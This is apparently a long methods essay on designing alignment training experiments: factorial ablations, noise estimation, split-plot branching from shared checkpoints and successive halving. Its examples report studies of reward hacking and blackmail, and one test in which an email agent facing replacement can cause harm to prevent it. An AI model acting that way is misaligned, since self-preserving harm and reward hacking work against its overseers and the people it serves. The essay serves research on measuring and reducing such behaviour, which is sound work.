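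The gate's interactions with the other switches do not explain the discrepancy. With the first seed, the gate's effect was less favourable in combination with Muon (GM = +0.011) and the hybrid (GH = +0.004), and more favourable with experts (GE = −0.007) and extra normalisation (GS = −0.006). These interactions nearly cancel, so subtracting their sum from the gate's main effect gives a predicted effect of +0.001 on the bare baseline, compared with the observed −0.019.

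The bare baseline had a loss 0.020 nats higher than the main effects and two-factor interactions predict, about four times the discrepancy of 0.005 that run-to-run noise would typically produce. Interactions among three or more switches could be responsible, or the baseline run may have been a bad one. If the run was bad, all five entries in the ablation table would be too large by roughly the same amount, because every comparison uses that run. Training the baseline again with two or three new seeds would take little compute and show whether it was.

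The average effect doesn't show whether to keep the gate, either. Sengupta points out that nobody ran the best model without it. The main effects and two-factor interactions predict that removing the gate would lower the loss by about 0.003 nats, but the same kind of prediction missed the baseline's loss by 0.020 nats. A developer who wanted to use the best recipe would need to run it without the gate to find out.

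### Reading the interactions

Six of the ten interaction estimates are clearly different from zero. Each also includes the three-factor interaction in the second column.

| Interaction | Alias | Estimate, nats |
|---|---|---|
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 |
| GM | SEH | +0.0116 |
| SE | GMH | −0.0111 |
| ME | GSH | −0.0092 |
| GE | MSH | −0.0068 |
| GS | MEH | −0.0052 |

If the three-factor interaction GSE is negligible, the first row means that the benefits of Muon and the hybrid partly overlap. Muon lowers the loss by 0.063 nats without the hybrid and by 0.038 with it, a difference of 0.024. MH is a more plausible source of this effect than GSE because Muon and the hybrid both have large main effects. In Li's survey of published factorial experiments, two-factor interactions of this kind were active about five times as often as three-factor interactions.

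The second row is harder to interpret. If it is GM, the gate lowers the loss by 0.010 nats without Muon and raises it by 0.013 with Muon. But SEH is at least as likely. All three of its factors have main effects, while the gate has almost none, and in Li's survey only 4.5% of two-factor interactions with one active parent were active, compared with 6.8% of all three-factor interactions.

The bare baseline belongs to the other half of the 32 combinations, so it gives some information about the aliases. For example, its high loss would make sense if the estimates for SE and ME were really due to GMH and GSH. But many other explanations fit equally well, because one extra run measures only the combined effect of all the higher-order interactions.

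The largest interaction is only an eighth of the effect of adding experts. Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, which is fair for the large improvements. But an interaction of 0.012 can determine whether a small refinement such as the gate helps or hurts.

### What the second seed added

Repeating the 16 combinations with a second seed reduced the standard errors by a factor of √2 and gave a direct estimate of noise. It could not separate the aliased effects, because both seeds used the same combinations.

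Sengupta could instead have run all 32 combinations once, with one seed for each half. Every effect would have had the same standard error, and no main effect or two-factor interaction would have been aliased. The higher-order interactions could have been used to estimate noise. Xampeny, Grima and Tort-Martorell (2017), in *Selecting significant effects in factorial designs*, recommend this approach when enough interactions are negligible, and note that a full 32-run design has 16 interactions among three or more factors. The full factorial looks like the better choice for a team that is certain it can complete 32 runs. But repeating a half gives a noise estimate that doesn't depend on higher-order interactions being small, which the bare baseline puts in some doubt, and it lets the team stop after 16 runs if the answer is already clear.

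Repetition also fails to expose errors that affect every seed. During development, Sengupta found that faulty normalisation code let the model use information from the next token, which it was supposed to predict. This produced a very low loss that a second seed would have reproduced. Smaller-scale tests had not revealed the fault. Sengupta found it by changing future tokens at the model's actual width and checking whether earlier predictions changed. An alignment experiment could have a similar problem if the added documents contained the test questions.

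### Estimating noise from the effects

With one seed, the statistical model estimates 16 quantities (the overall average, five main effects and ten interactions) from 16 losses, so it fits perfectly and leaves no residual for estimating noise. Sengupta therefore began with a method that the statistician Russell Lenth published in 1989, which estimates noise from the effects themselves. If most effects are zero, most of the estimates are pure noise, and their typical size shows how large the noise is. The method has three steps, applied here to the first seed.

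1. Ignore the signs of the 15 effects and take their median, 0.0094. Multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0141. The factor of 1.5 converts the median size of normally distributed noise into its standard deviation.
2. Set aside any effect larger than 2.5 times this figure, or 0.035, as probably real. This removes E, M and H.
3. Take the median of the remaining 12 effects, 0.0068, and multiply it by 1.5. The result, 0.0102, is the pseudo standard error.

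The standard error of an effect estimated from 16 runs is half the run-to-run standard deviation, so this implies a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats. The repeated runs gave 0.0036 nats, less than a fifth of that. Sengupta calculated the smaller figure from the differences between the two seeds for 15 of the combinations and from five runs of the hybrid alone.

Because of this overestimate, a team with one seed would have dismissed real effects as noise. For 15 effects, Lenth's original rule multiplies the pseudo standard error by 2.57, which gives a margin of 0.026 nats. Only experts, Muon and the hybrid exceed it, so the team would have dismissed extra normalisation and all six interactions in the table above. Extra normalisation would still have fallen just short with a multiplier of 2, which missed fewer real effects in simulations by Xampeny and colleagues.

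The first 16 runs would have been enough to detect all seven effects if a good value for σ had been available. With σ at 0.0036, the margin for a single seed is 0.0060 even after Sengupta's correction for making 15 comparisons, and all seven effects exceed it in the first seed's results. Four extra runs of one combination could have provided a rough estimate of σ, for a total of 20 runs instead of 32. If that estimate had also been 0.0036, the margin for any single effect would have been 0.0050. This shortcut assumes that the repeated combination is about as noisy as the others.

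Lenth's method failed here because too many effects were real. *Package ‘unrepx’* (Lenth, 2022), a statistical software manual, states the assumption that most effects are inactive and "only a handful are active". After Sengupta repeated the runs, ten of the 15 effects were distinguishable from zero. The final median in step 3 is halfway between GE and GS, both among the ten.

Lenth's method tends to be cautious even when its assumption holds. In *Controlling IER and EER in replicated regular two-level factorial experiments*, Li, Akinlawon and Zhao (2025) simulated experiments with 16 combinations, three runs of each, and four real effects out of 15. Lenth's method detected one typical main effect 26% of the time, while the usual test based on repeated runs detected it 51% of the time. But that test's false-positive rate rose from the intended 5% to about 8% when some combinations were much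 noisier than others. Sengupta's estimate also assumes equal noise in every combination, and two seeds are too few to check this.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos call repeating a recipe with new seeds "the control condition rather than an additional experiment", because it shows how much results differ when only the seed changes. This is a good reason to include a few repeats in the original budget.

### Other recent designs

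Researchers have begun to use similar designs for other parts of AI systems, where a trial often takes much less compute than a training run.

- Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested four additions to a coding agent in eight of the 16 combinations, and found that semantic search lowered the average score while the other three made little difference.
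- *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 components of a prompt with 21 prompts, each containing exactly three of them.
- *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used an algorithm to select 242 of 30,720 configurations of a document-retrieval system, enough to estimate 232 quantities with ten comparisons left over for noise.
- Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, studied designs that assign combinations at random, as biologists do with large numbers of cells, and proved that giving each treatment a 50% chance is close to optimal.
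- Chavarro Polania used the same 16-run half fraction as Sengupta to screen small pretraining recipes.

*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) instead ran a full factorial, testing all eight combinations of three changes to a small training recipe with at least three seeds each. It treats the seeds as blocks, which leaves about two degrees of freedom for most of its intervals and so makes them wide. Blocking by seed would have removed almost no variation in Sengupta's experiment. The average loss over the 16 combinations, calculated from the published effects, differed by less than 0.001 nats between seeds, even though all runs with the same seed saw identical batches of data.

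### Would misalignment rates behave as well?

Sengupta's results apply to one corpus and one small scale. The model with experts has about three times as many total parameters as the baseline, so its gain may come partly from its size. Sengupta chose one learning rate for each optimiser and did not tune each architecture separately, so the apparent overlap between Muon and the hybrid could simply be because the hybrid needed a different rate. The most important limit for an alignment team is that Sengupta measured only loss.

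Loss is an unusually precise measure. With 32 runs, Sengupta could detect effects larger than about 1.2σ. If the misalignment rate has a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, the same design could detect effects larger than about 4.8 points. That would be enough to detect the main effects of adding documents (31 points) and filtering (9 points) in Tice and colleagues' base models, but not their 4.4-point interaction.

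Scores based on right and wrong answers are generally noisier than loss. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured the ratio of the spread of scores among different models to the fluctuation of one model's score near the end of training. For 1-billion-parameter models, the ratio for the average score across 30 benchmarks was 10 with the usual scores, such as accuracy, and 31.5 with a loss-based score on the correct answers. For a set of programming problems, it rose from 2 to 42. A misalignment rate, like accuracy, is based on right and wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, a team could also record the probability that the model gives to the misaligned option, which may reveal smaller changes. The team would still need the rate, because a shift in probability may not change what the model does.

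A standard deviation can also be a poor summary of how runs differ. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes tasks that a model of a given size either solves reliably or fails entirely, depending on its seed, even though the loss falls smoothly. If a misaligned behaviour appeared this way in half of all seeds, two seeds would agree half the time, and a team could mistake that agreement for low noise.

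Some alignment results vary this much. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the most effective method for reducing reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) lowered the misalignment rate by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points across runs. It made the problem worse in roughly a fifth of the runs. With that much variation, 32 runs could detect only effects larger than about 34 points.

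A few runs can still be enough to show a large effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared groups of four or five reinforcement learning runs, with one score per run. Two of the comparisons had a permutation-test p-value of 0.008, which is the share of possible regroupings that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. This is the smallest value possible with five runs per group, because ten runs can be divided in 252 ways and only two of these, the actual grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped, give a difference that large.

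Interactions may also be larger in alignment training than in Sengupta's experiment. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on their charter of rules raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 points when the next step was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The gap between these effects is 26 points, nearly as large as the bigger effect. Whether a team detects such an interaction also depends on the test it uses. The 2% of profit-favouring examples overrode the charter in the model's decisions, but in chat the model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A team that scored only the chat answers would have missed the change in decisions.

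## Branching several treatments from one checkpoint

To find out whether an early intervention's effect depends on the later recipe, a team has to put the same early-stage model through more than one recipe. To save compute, the team can train the early stage once, save a checkpoint and start a separate branch from it for each recipe. The shared early training is called the trunk.

### What a shared trunk saves

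A proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research, would test whether methods that developers normally use after pretraining work better in the middle of it. The applicants plan to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text and save five checkpoints, one every 20 billion tokens. From each checkpoint they would start four branches: one with supervised fine-tuning, two with methods that learn from better and worse answers, and one with reinforcement learning. Each branch would then return to ordinary pretraining until it reached 100 billion tokens.

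| Part of the design | Tokens per branch, billions | Total, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | – | 100 |
| Four branches from 20% | 80 | 320 |
| Four branches from 40% | 60 | 240 |
| Four branches from 60% | 40 | 160 |
| Four branches from 80% | 20 | 80 |
| Four branches from 100% | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 models | | 900 |

Training the 20 models separately would take 2,000 billion tokens, so branching saves 55%. In general, if *b* branches leave the trunk after an average fraction *f* of the training, they take the compute of 1 + *b*(1 − *f*) full runs instead of *b*, which saves a fraction *f* − 1/*b*. Here *f* is 0.6, so the saving stays below 60% however many branches are added. If all 20 branches started 90% of the way through training, they would take the compute of three full runs and save 85%.

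The full plan adds a fifth method, ordinary training on documents about a model specification, and repeats everything on a second trunk. It would use 2,200 billion tokens instead of 5,000 billion, and pretraining would cost about $56,000 instead of $128,000 at the applicants' estimates of speed and price. Manifund had approved the project by September 2026, but it had no results yet, and its listing had shown no bids from funders in August.

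Branching late saves the most compute, and it may be enough for some interventions. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their aligned documents by adding them in the last tenth of training. But a team that only branches late would miss any benefit that depends on starting early. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that the advantage of starting an intervention at the first token rather than in midtraining grew with the pretraining budget, particularly on harder tests and on tests unlike the training data.

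### Whole plots and subplots

In agricultural experiments, some factors can be changed only on large areas of land. *Split-Plot Designs* (Jones and Nachtsheim, 2009) gives the example of testing two irrigation methods and two fertilisers on four fields. An irrigation method needs a whole field, but each half of a field can have its own fertiliser. The experimenter therefore randomly assigns irrigation methods to fields, then randomly assigns fertilisers to the halves of each field. The fields are called whole plots and the halves subplots. Fisher introduced this split-plot design in 1925.

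In split-plot terms, a trunk is a whole plot and its branches are subplots. An intervention that acts before the branches separate, such as filtering the pretraining data, is a whole-plot factor, and testing it requires at least two trunks. The choice of fine-tuning data or reinforcement learning method is a subplot factor, which can vary between branches of the same trunk.

An experiment on steel bars shows why the distinction matters. The experimenters heated a furnace six times, twice each to 360, 370 and 380 °C, and each time put in four bars, each with a different coating. They then measured how well the bars resisted corrosion.

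| Temperature | Average of four bars, one heating | Average of four bars, other heating |
|---|---|---|
| 360 °C | 78 | 35 |
| 370 °C | 82 | 138 |
| 380 °C | 160 | 113 |

Two heatings to the same temperature differed by 43 to 56 points. From the individual measurements, we can estimate that the standard deviation was about 34 points between heatings and only 11 points between bars within a heating.

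An analysis that treats the 24 bars as independent merges these two kinds of noise. It finds a significant effect of temperature (p = 0.003) but not of coating (p = 0.39). The correct analysis compares temperatures against the variation between heatings, and coatings against the variation within them. It gives the opposite result, with p = 0.21 for temperature and p = 0.002 for coating. The interaction between the two also becomes significant (p = 0.02, down from 0.85). Temperature may well matter, since average resistance rose from 57 to 110 to 137, but six heatings are too few to establish it.

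An alignment team that counted 24 branches from six trunks as 24 independent runs would likewise be too confident about its pretraining interventions and could miss real differences between fine-tuning recipes.

### The two error terms

Let σ_w be the standard deviation between trunks trained the same way, and σ_s the standard deviation between same-treatment branches of one trunk. Suppose there are *W* trunks with *s* branches each, and every factor has two levels in a balanced design.

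A late factor is on in half the branches of every trunk, so each trunk acts as a block and only the noise between branches remains:

variance of a late factor's effect = 4σ_s²/(Ws).

An early factor is on in every branch of half the trunks. The average of one trunk's branches has variance σ_w² + σ_s²/s, and the average over W/2 trunks has 2/W times that. Subtracting one such average from another doubles the variance, so

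variance of an early factor's effect = 4σ_w²/W + 4σ_s²/(Ws).

Extra branches shrink only the second term. The interaction between an early and a late factor has the smaller variance, 4σ_s²/(Ws), because it compares late effects measured within trunks. A split-plot design therefore estimates an early intervention's average effect less precisely than it estimates how much that effect depends on the later recipe.

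The next table assumes that σ_w is 3 points and σ_s is 2 points, and that the team ends up with 16 models.

| Trunks | Branches per trunk | Standard error, late factor | Standard error, early factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.0 | no estimate |
| 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If a trunk shifts all its branches equally, as the formulas assume, one trunk is as good as eight for comparing late recipes, and better than 16 separate runs. But one trunk provides no information about variation between trunks, however many branches it has. An experiment with one trunk therefore can't detect whether the difference between two recipes would have been larger from another trunk.

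With few trunks, the estimate of σ_w is also poor. Purdue University's *Split-Plot Designs* notes that tests of whole-plot factors have less power because fewer degrees of freedom are available for their error. One early factor and four trunks leave only two degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval for the factor's effect extends 4.3 standard errors either way. With only one trunk per early treatment, there is no direct estimate of σ_w. Jones and Nachtsheim emphasise that experimenters must reset a whole-plot factor for each new whole plot, even if its level stays the same. Here, that means training a new trunk with a new seed rather than loading the same checkpoint twice.

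The best number of branches depends on the relative costs. If a trunk costs C_w and a branch costs C_s, the most precise estimate of an early factor for a fixed budget comes from

s = (σ_s/σ_w) × √(C_w/C_s)

branches per trunk. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, report figures that work out at about 5,000 GPU-hours for one pretraining run and 16 for one fine-tuning run. With the values of σ in the table, the formula gives about 12 branches per trunk. Four trunks with four fine-tuned branches each would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, compared with 80,000 for 16 separate pipelines.

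σ_s also depends on when the branches separate. Branches that separate at 20% of pretraining have more training left in which to drift apart than branches that separate just before fine-tuning.

### Which stage the seeds repeat

Repeating a stage with new seeds measures only the noise that enters at that stage or later. The Manifund design would produce 208 final models from two trunks. For each trunk, method and checkpoint, the applicants would apply the method with four seeds, but their budget covers continued pretraining for only one of those four. They would then fine-tune each resulting model with four new seeds.

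For a method applied at 20, 40, 60 or 80%, the eight final models therefore come from two independent pretraining histories. The four fine-tuning seeds give a good estimate of fine-tuning noise, but the comparison between methods has only two replicates. The applicants say they could roughly halve the total cost, from $773,000 to $390,000, by using one trunk. They would then have no replicates of the continued pretraining and could not check whether the best method on one trunk was also the best on another.

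### OpenAI's three branches

In its midtraining test from March 2026, OpenAI branched three runs from one checkpoint. One run trained on documents about aligned AIs, one on documents about misaligned AIs, and one on neither. The team then gave all three the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. It left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three models scored similarly on science and programming tests.

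The branches ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the gaps between them were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' models. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in conversation. OpenAI used seven chat tests, including one for deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT traffic and one for blackmail. The branches with aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores on five of them. The aligned documents gave better results on blackmail, and the misaligned documents on concern for human well-being. Both branches did at least as well as the one with no documents on all seven tests. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model. On tests where the model acts as an agent, no branch was consistently best.

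The effect of these documents most likely depends on the later training stage. Tice and colleagues' models still showed a large effect after fine-tuning and preference training, whereas little of it seems to have remained after reasoning training, except on closely related questions. In OpenAI's models, reinforcement learning improved the scores on every chat test except blackmail, and it had a larger effect than the choice of documents. But OpenAI used only one recipe for the later training, so its experiment cannot separate the effect of that recipe from the other differences between the two studies.

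The lack of repeated runs further limits the conclusions. Noise from pretraining cancels because the branches share a trunk, but σ_s is unknown. If the documents had no effect, three branches would still finish in the expected order one time in six. The multiple-choice result is less likely to be chance because it agrees with Tice and colleagues' result. The lack of a difference on the other tests is harder to interpret because a comparison of two single branches has a standard error of 1.4σ_s. If σ_s were 3 points, such a comparison would miss a true difference of 8 points about half the time. The three runs are good evidence against a large benefit on most of these tests after this particular post-training, but they cannot rule out a moderate one. The surprising results in favour of misaligned documents could be due to a single unusual branch.

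### Different documents before the same fine-tuning

Anthropic's work on model specification midtraining, published two months later, started from the idea that fine-tuning examples are often consistent with several motives. In the original cheese experiment, Li and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the affordability documents and another on the America documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

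The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed weaker versions of these preferences. The early stage therefore changed what the models learned from the later stage, which is an interaction between stages. Li and colleagues used four training seeds, so this evidence is stronger than a comparison of single branches.

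A similar pattern appeared in a more realistic test, where a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to do harm to prevent it. For Qwen3-32B, training on specification documents and then fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 54% to 7%. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included written reasoning about the specification, lowered it to 14%.

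The benefit of the documents depended on how much fine-tuning followed, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same misalignment rate. But when the examples included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B eventually did about as well without the documents, and the misalignment rate came close to zero either way. This may be another floor effect, and this part of the study used only one seed. A team that tested only one amount of fine-tuning could have concluded that the documents were useless, if it used 80,000 reasoning examples, or expected too much from them, if it used 1,250.

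Li and colleagues' results do not contradict OpenAI's, because the two experiments used different training data. Li and colleagues used documents that explained a specification and fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of behaviour that followed it. OpenAI used stories about other AIs and post-trained the model on mathematics and programming, so nothing connected the stories to the model's own conduct.

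### When the intervention starts

An intervention's start time can also interact with later choices. Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web text to explain the dangers, added examples of refusals and, in one version, tagged harmful passages with a special marker. They started these interventions after 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining, using only safe text until then, and trained another model only on safe text.

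With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20 or 60% were the safest, and the model with only safe text was the least safe. A starting time of 0% was best when the researchers used a decoding method that discards possible answers when the model predicts the harmful-content marker. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, 0% was still best with this decoding method, while about 20% was best with ordinary sampling. So a developer needs to know how the finished model will generate answers before choosing the starting time.

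The error bands on these safety results come from five samples of each model's answers, not from five training runs, so small differences between starting times could be due to the seed. Models that start the intervention earlier also get more intervention data, but Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not simply increase with the amount of such data, which suggests that timing matters separately. Anyone repeating the study could branch the models that start the intervention at 20% and 60% of training from the model that never starts it, since all three begin with the same safe text. This would save 480 of the 2,400 billion tokens for one set of four models.

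### Differences that appear only in the next stage

Two branches can look the same after one training stage and diverge in the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens of training and trained six branches on 500 million tokens each. One branch was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Because the checkpoint already existed, the six branches needed only 3 billion new tokens, compared with 297 billion for six full runs.

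After identical fine-tuning, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then trained both on the same pairs of better and worse answers, meant to make the models more helpful. The web branch's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety branch's by 24.0. This 8.2-point gap is a difference of differences, so the interaction between the text and the preference training is 4.1 points under the convention that halves it. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic produced a similar gap of 10.8 points. A team that stopped testing after fine-tuning would have concluded that the safety text did nothing. However, the safety branch also refused more harmless requests.

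The 8.2-point gap had a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds, but the seeds covered only fine-tuning and later stages, and all six branches share one trunk. The best evidence that the result isn't peculiar to that trunk is a repetition with another model, Pythia-1B, where refusal fell by 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. Lu and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence because the two Pythia branches started from different refusal rates.

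Two of their other tests show risks of branching early to save compute. Refusal fell by an average of 36 points when another 500 million tokens of web text followed the safety text, compared with 21 when the safety text came last, so the effect of an intervention in the middle of pretraining may fade before training ends. The gap between the web and safety branches also shrank when the team started from later checkpoints, from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The same 500 million tokens equaled 1% of the earlier training at the first of these checkpoints and about 0.01% at the last. A result from an early checkpoint can therefore greatly overstate what the same amount of text would do to a fully trained model.

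### Crossing early interventions with two later recipes

The most direct way to detect such dependence is to test every early treatment with at least two later recipes. Baines and colleagues did this with their charter of rules for assigning ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of either documents about the charter or unrelated text, then fine-tuned each model in several ways. The table shows how often the models then followed the charter when it conflicted with profit.

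| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Effect of documents, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fit both charter and profit | 90% | 37% | +53 |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | +15 |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | +8 |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The average effect of 19 points describes none of the four recipes well. The limits at 0 and 100% explain only part of the variation, because the effect in log-odds also falls, from 2.7 in the top row to about 1 in the third. The zero in the bottom row is a ceiling effect. When Baines and colleagues tested two rules that the fine-tuning had not demonstrated, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% under the same recipe. Most cells have only one seed, but a difference as large as 53 versus 8 points is unlikely to be noise.

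Adding a second recipe usually takes little extra compute. The applicants in the Manifund proposal estimate that their larger model, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, needs 10,000 GPU-hours for one trunk and 55 for one full post-training. Post-training every trunk a second time would add about half a per cent. One recipe should be the one the team expects to use. The other should be a plausible change from it, such as using reinforcement learning in place of supervised fine-tuning, or including a small share of examples that conflict with the intervention. If the intervention helps about equally under both, the team has some reason to expect it to still help if the recipe changes. If not, the team should report the two effects separately and base its decision on the recipe it will use.

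When post-training takes most of the compute, as it can for reasoning models, a shortcut called grafting can avoid repeating it for each treatment. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) propose the method in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They train the pretrained checkpoint on the new documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to a model that has already been post-trained. They have used grafting on models with up to 284 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues used a version of it to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

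Grafting reuses a post-training run done without the documents, so it cannot reproduce any effect they would have had on that run, such as the slower loss of refusals in Lu and colleagues' safety branch. A team can use grafts to compare many sets of documents, but it still needs to train on the most promising sets in the real order, with post-training after the documents.

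## Screening first and spending later: a staged experiment and sequential rules

A team without enough compute for a full run of every candidate can test many of them briefly and train only the most promising for longer. It can plan these stages in advance, or use a rule to decide after each result which candidates continue. The study of small pretraining recipes that gave the earlier estimate of ρ follows a mostly planned sequence, and it includes enough longer runs to check predictions based on the short ones.

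### Five settings screened in minutes

Chavarro Polania made 613 runs of a small language model, each on a single GPU. The first 48 tested five training settings using the 16-run half fraction with E = ABCD, once each at 2, 5 and 10 minutes per run, with one seed. Together they took about four and a half hours of training, less than a fifth of the time taken by a single 24-hour run at the end of the study. Another 160 runs repeated the 5- and 10-minute screens with five seeds per combination.

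The table shows each setting's main effect on prediction error in bits per byte, so positive numbers mean that the high level was worse.

| Setting | Low | High | 2 minutes, one seed | 5 minutes, five seeds | 10 minutes, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, depth in layers | 6 | 8 | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
| B, width relative to depth | 48 | 72 | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| C, learning rate of the weight matrices | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
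| D, tokens per batch | 262,144 | 524,288 | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
| E, share of the run with a falling learning rate | 25% | 50% | +0.045 | +0.005 | −0.001 |

The first four effects keep their signs but shrink by a factor of five or more between 2 and 10 minutes, probably because every run has a time limit. Bigger models and bigger batches both reduce the number of updates that fit in a run, which matters most when there is time for very few. A short screen can therefore get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong.

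Even the direction of an effect may change in longer runs. At a width setting of 64, between the two levels in the screen, the deeper model was worse by 0.117 after 2 minutes and by 0.019 after 5, but very slightly better after 10.

At 2 minutes, the fifth setting's effect was three-quarters the size of the learning rate's, but with five seeds the estimates at 5 and 10 minutes were indistinguishable from zero. The confidence intervals at 5 minutes imply a standard deviation of about 0.032 between runs, so a 16-run screen with one seed would have a standard error of about 0.016, and probably more at 2 minutes. The 2-minute estimate of 0.045 could therefore be partly luck, or it could be a real effect that disappeared by 5 minutes. We can't tell which, because Chavarro Polania did not repeat the full 2-minute screen with new seeds.

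The next stage fixed the batch size at its low level and ran all 16 combinations of the other four settings, which removed the aliasing between their interactions. The largest interaction, between depth and width, fell from 0.010 at 5 minutes to 0.005 at 10. Depth's own effect fell faster, so the interaction grew from 44% to 58% of the size of that effect. All these runs used the same seed, so their narrow error bars leave out variation between seeds.

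### What counts against the screen

Chavarro Polania compared the screen with random search using the same compute, in five batches of 16 recipes sampled from the 32 combinations. In three of the five batches, the best recipe did at least as well as the best in the original 10-minute screen. The margins were tiny. The same recipe was best in two batches, scoring 1.0900 in one and 1.0908 in the other, compared with 1.0907 for the screen's best.

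This was an easy task for random search. All five winners had the shallow model and the small batch. Eight of the 32 combinations have both, and 16 random draws have a 99% chance of including at least one of those eight and a 40% chance of including any particular combination. Greedy search, which kept a change whenever it improved the result, also did well, reaching 1.0903 in 15 runs.

Longer runs raised a more serious problem. Chavarro Polania tried the intermediate width to refine the screen's results, then trained four recipes for 60 minutes with four seeds each. The second machine had a different GPU, operating system and software setup.

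| Recipe | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined: deep, intermediate width | 1.096 | 0.975 | 1.004 |
| Best from greedy search | 1.090 | 0.982 | between 1.011 and 1.036 |
| Best from the screen | 1.089 | 0.984 | 1.036 |
| Control, chosen in advance as a poor recipe | 1.140 | 1.002 | 1.011 |

The screen's winner had fallen to third place by 60 minutes, and on the second machine it came last, behind the control. Only the refined recipe kept its place. It also had the lowest average error after 12 and 24 hours on both machines, though with only two seeds per recipe. The other two recipes in those long runs, greedy search's best and the control, finished in opposite orders on the two machines. The refined model has 50 million parameters, compared with 40 million for the greedy and screened winners, so its advantage may come from its size rather than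 from the staged procedure used to find it.

Chavarro Polania concedes that the screen does not reliably find better recipes than random search, but argues that its value is "attribution and disciplined refinement". Random search found good recipes without showing what made them good. The screen showed that the batch size mattered most and the learning-rate schedule hardly at all, so later experiments can focus on the batch size.

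That defence is fair, but an attribution holds only for the run length that produced it. A reader of the 10-minute table would have avoided the deeper model, which was the better choice at 60 minutes. A team screening alignment data interventions in short runs should therefore use its estimates only to drop clear losers, and measure the effects of the remaining interventions again at full length.

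### Successive halving

Successive halving drops candidates by a fixed rule. All candidates train for a short time, then the worse half stop and the rest each get twice as much compute in the next round. This repeats until one is left. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied this existing algorithm to partly trained models. With *n* candidates and a total budget *B*, each round gets B/log₂(n), shared equally among the remaining candidates.

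For 16 candidates and 64 billion tokens, there are four rounds of 16 billion tokens.

| Round | Candidates | New tokens each, billions | Total each, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

Training all 16 candidates on 15 billion tokens each would take 240 billion tokens, so halving saves 73%. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, halving typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than standard methods.

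The rule assumes that early ranks resemble final ranks. The next table gives invented misalignment rates for two of the 16 candidates, along with the highest rate that survives each cut.

| Tokens, billions | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast starter | 38% | 30% | 26% | 24% |
| Slow starter | 47% | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| Highest rate that survives | 45% | 33% | 27% | 24% |

Halving stops the slow starter after a billion tokens and chooses the fast starter, whose final rate would be 22%, compared with 12% for the slow starter. The team would not see either final rate, because it would not have trained that far.

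Something similar would have happened with Chavarro Polania's four recipes on the first machine. Halving them after 10 minutes would have kept the winners of the screen and the greedy search and dropped the refined recipe, the eventual winner. (The comparison is rough because each 10-minute run completed its own learning-rate schedule, whereas halving would look at longer runs partway through theirs.)

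Jamieson and Talwalkar state when an early comparison is reliable. Suppose that after *t* steps every candidate's score is within γ(t) of its final value. Two candidates whose final values differ by Δ are certain to be in the right order once γ(t) is less than Δ/2. For example, if the final misalignment rates differ by 6 points, the order is certain once both current rates are less than 3 points from their final values. But nobody knows γ in advance, and a candidate can always improve late, so no partial result can prove that a candidate is or isn't the best.

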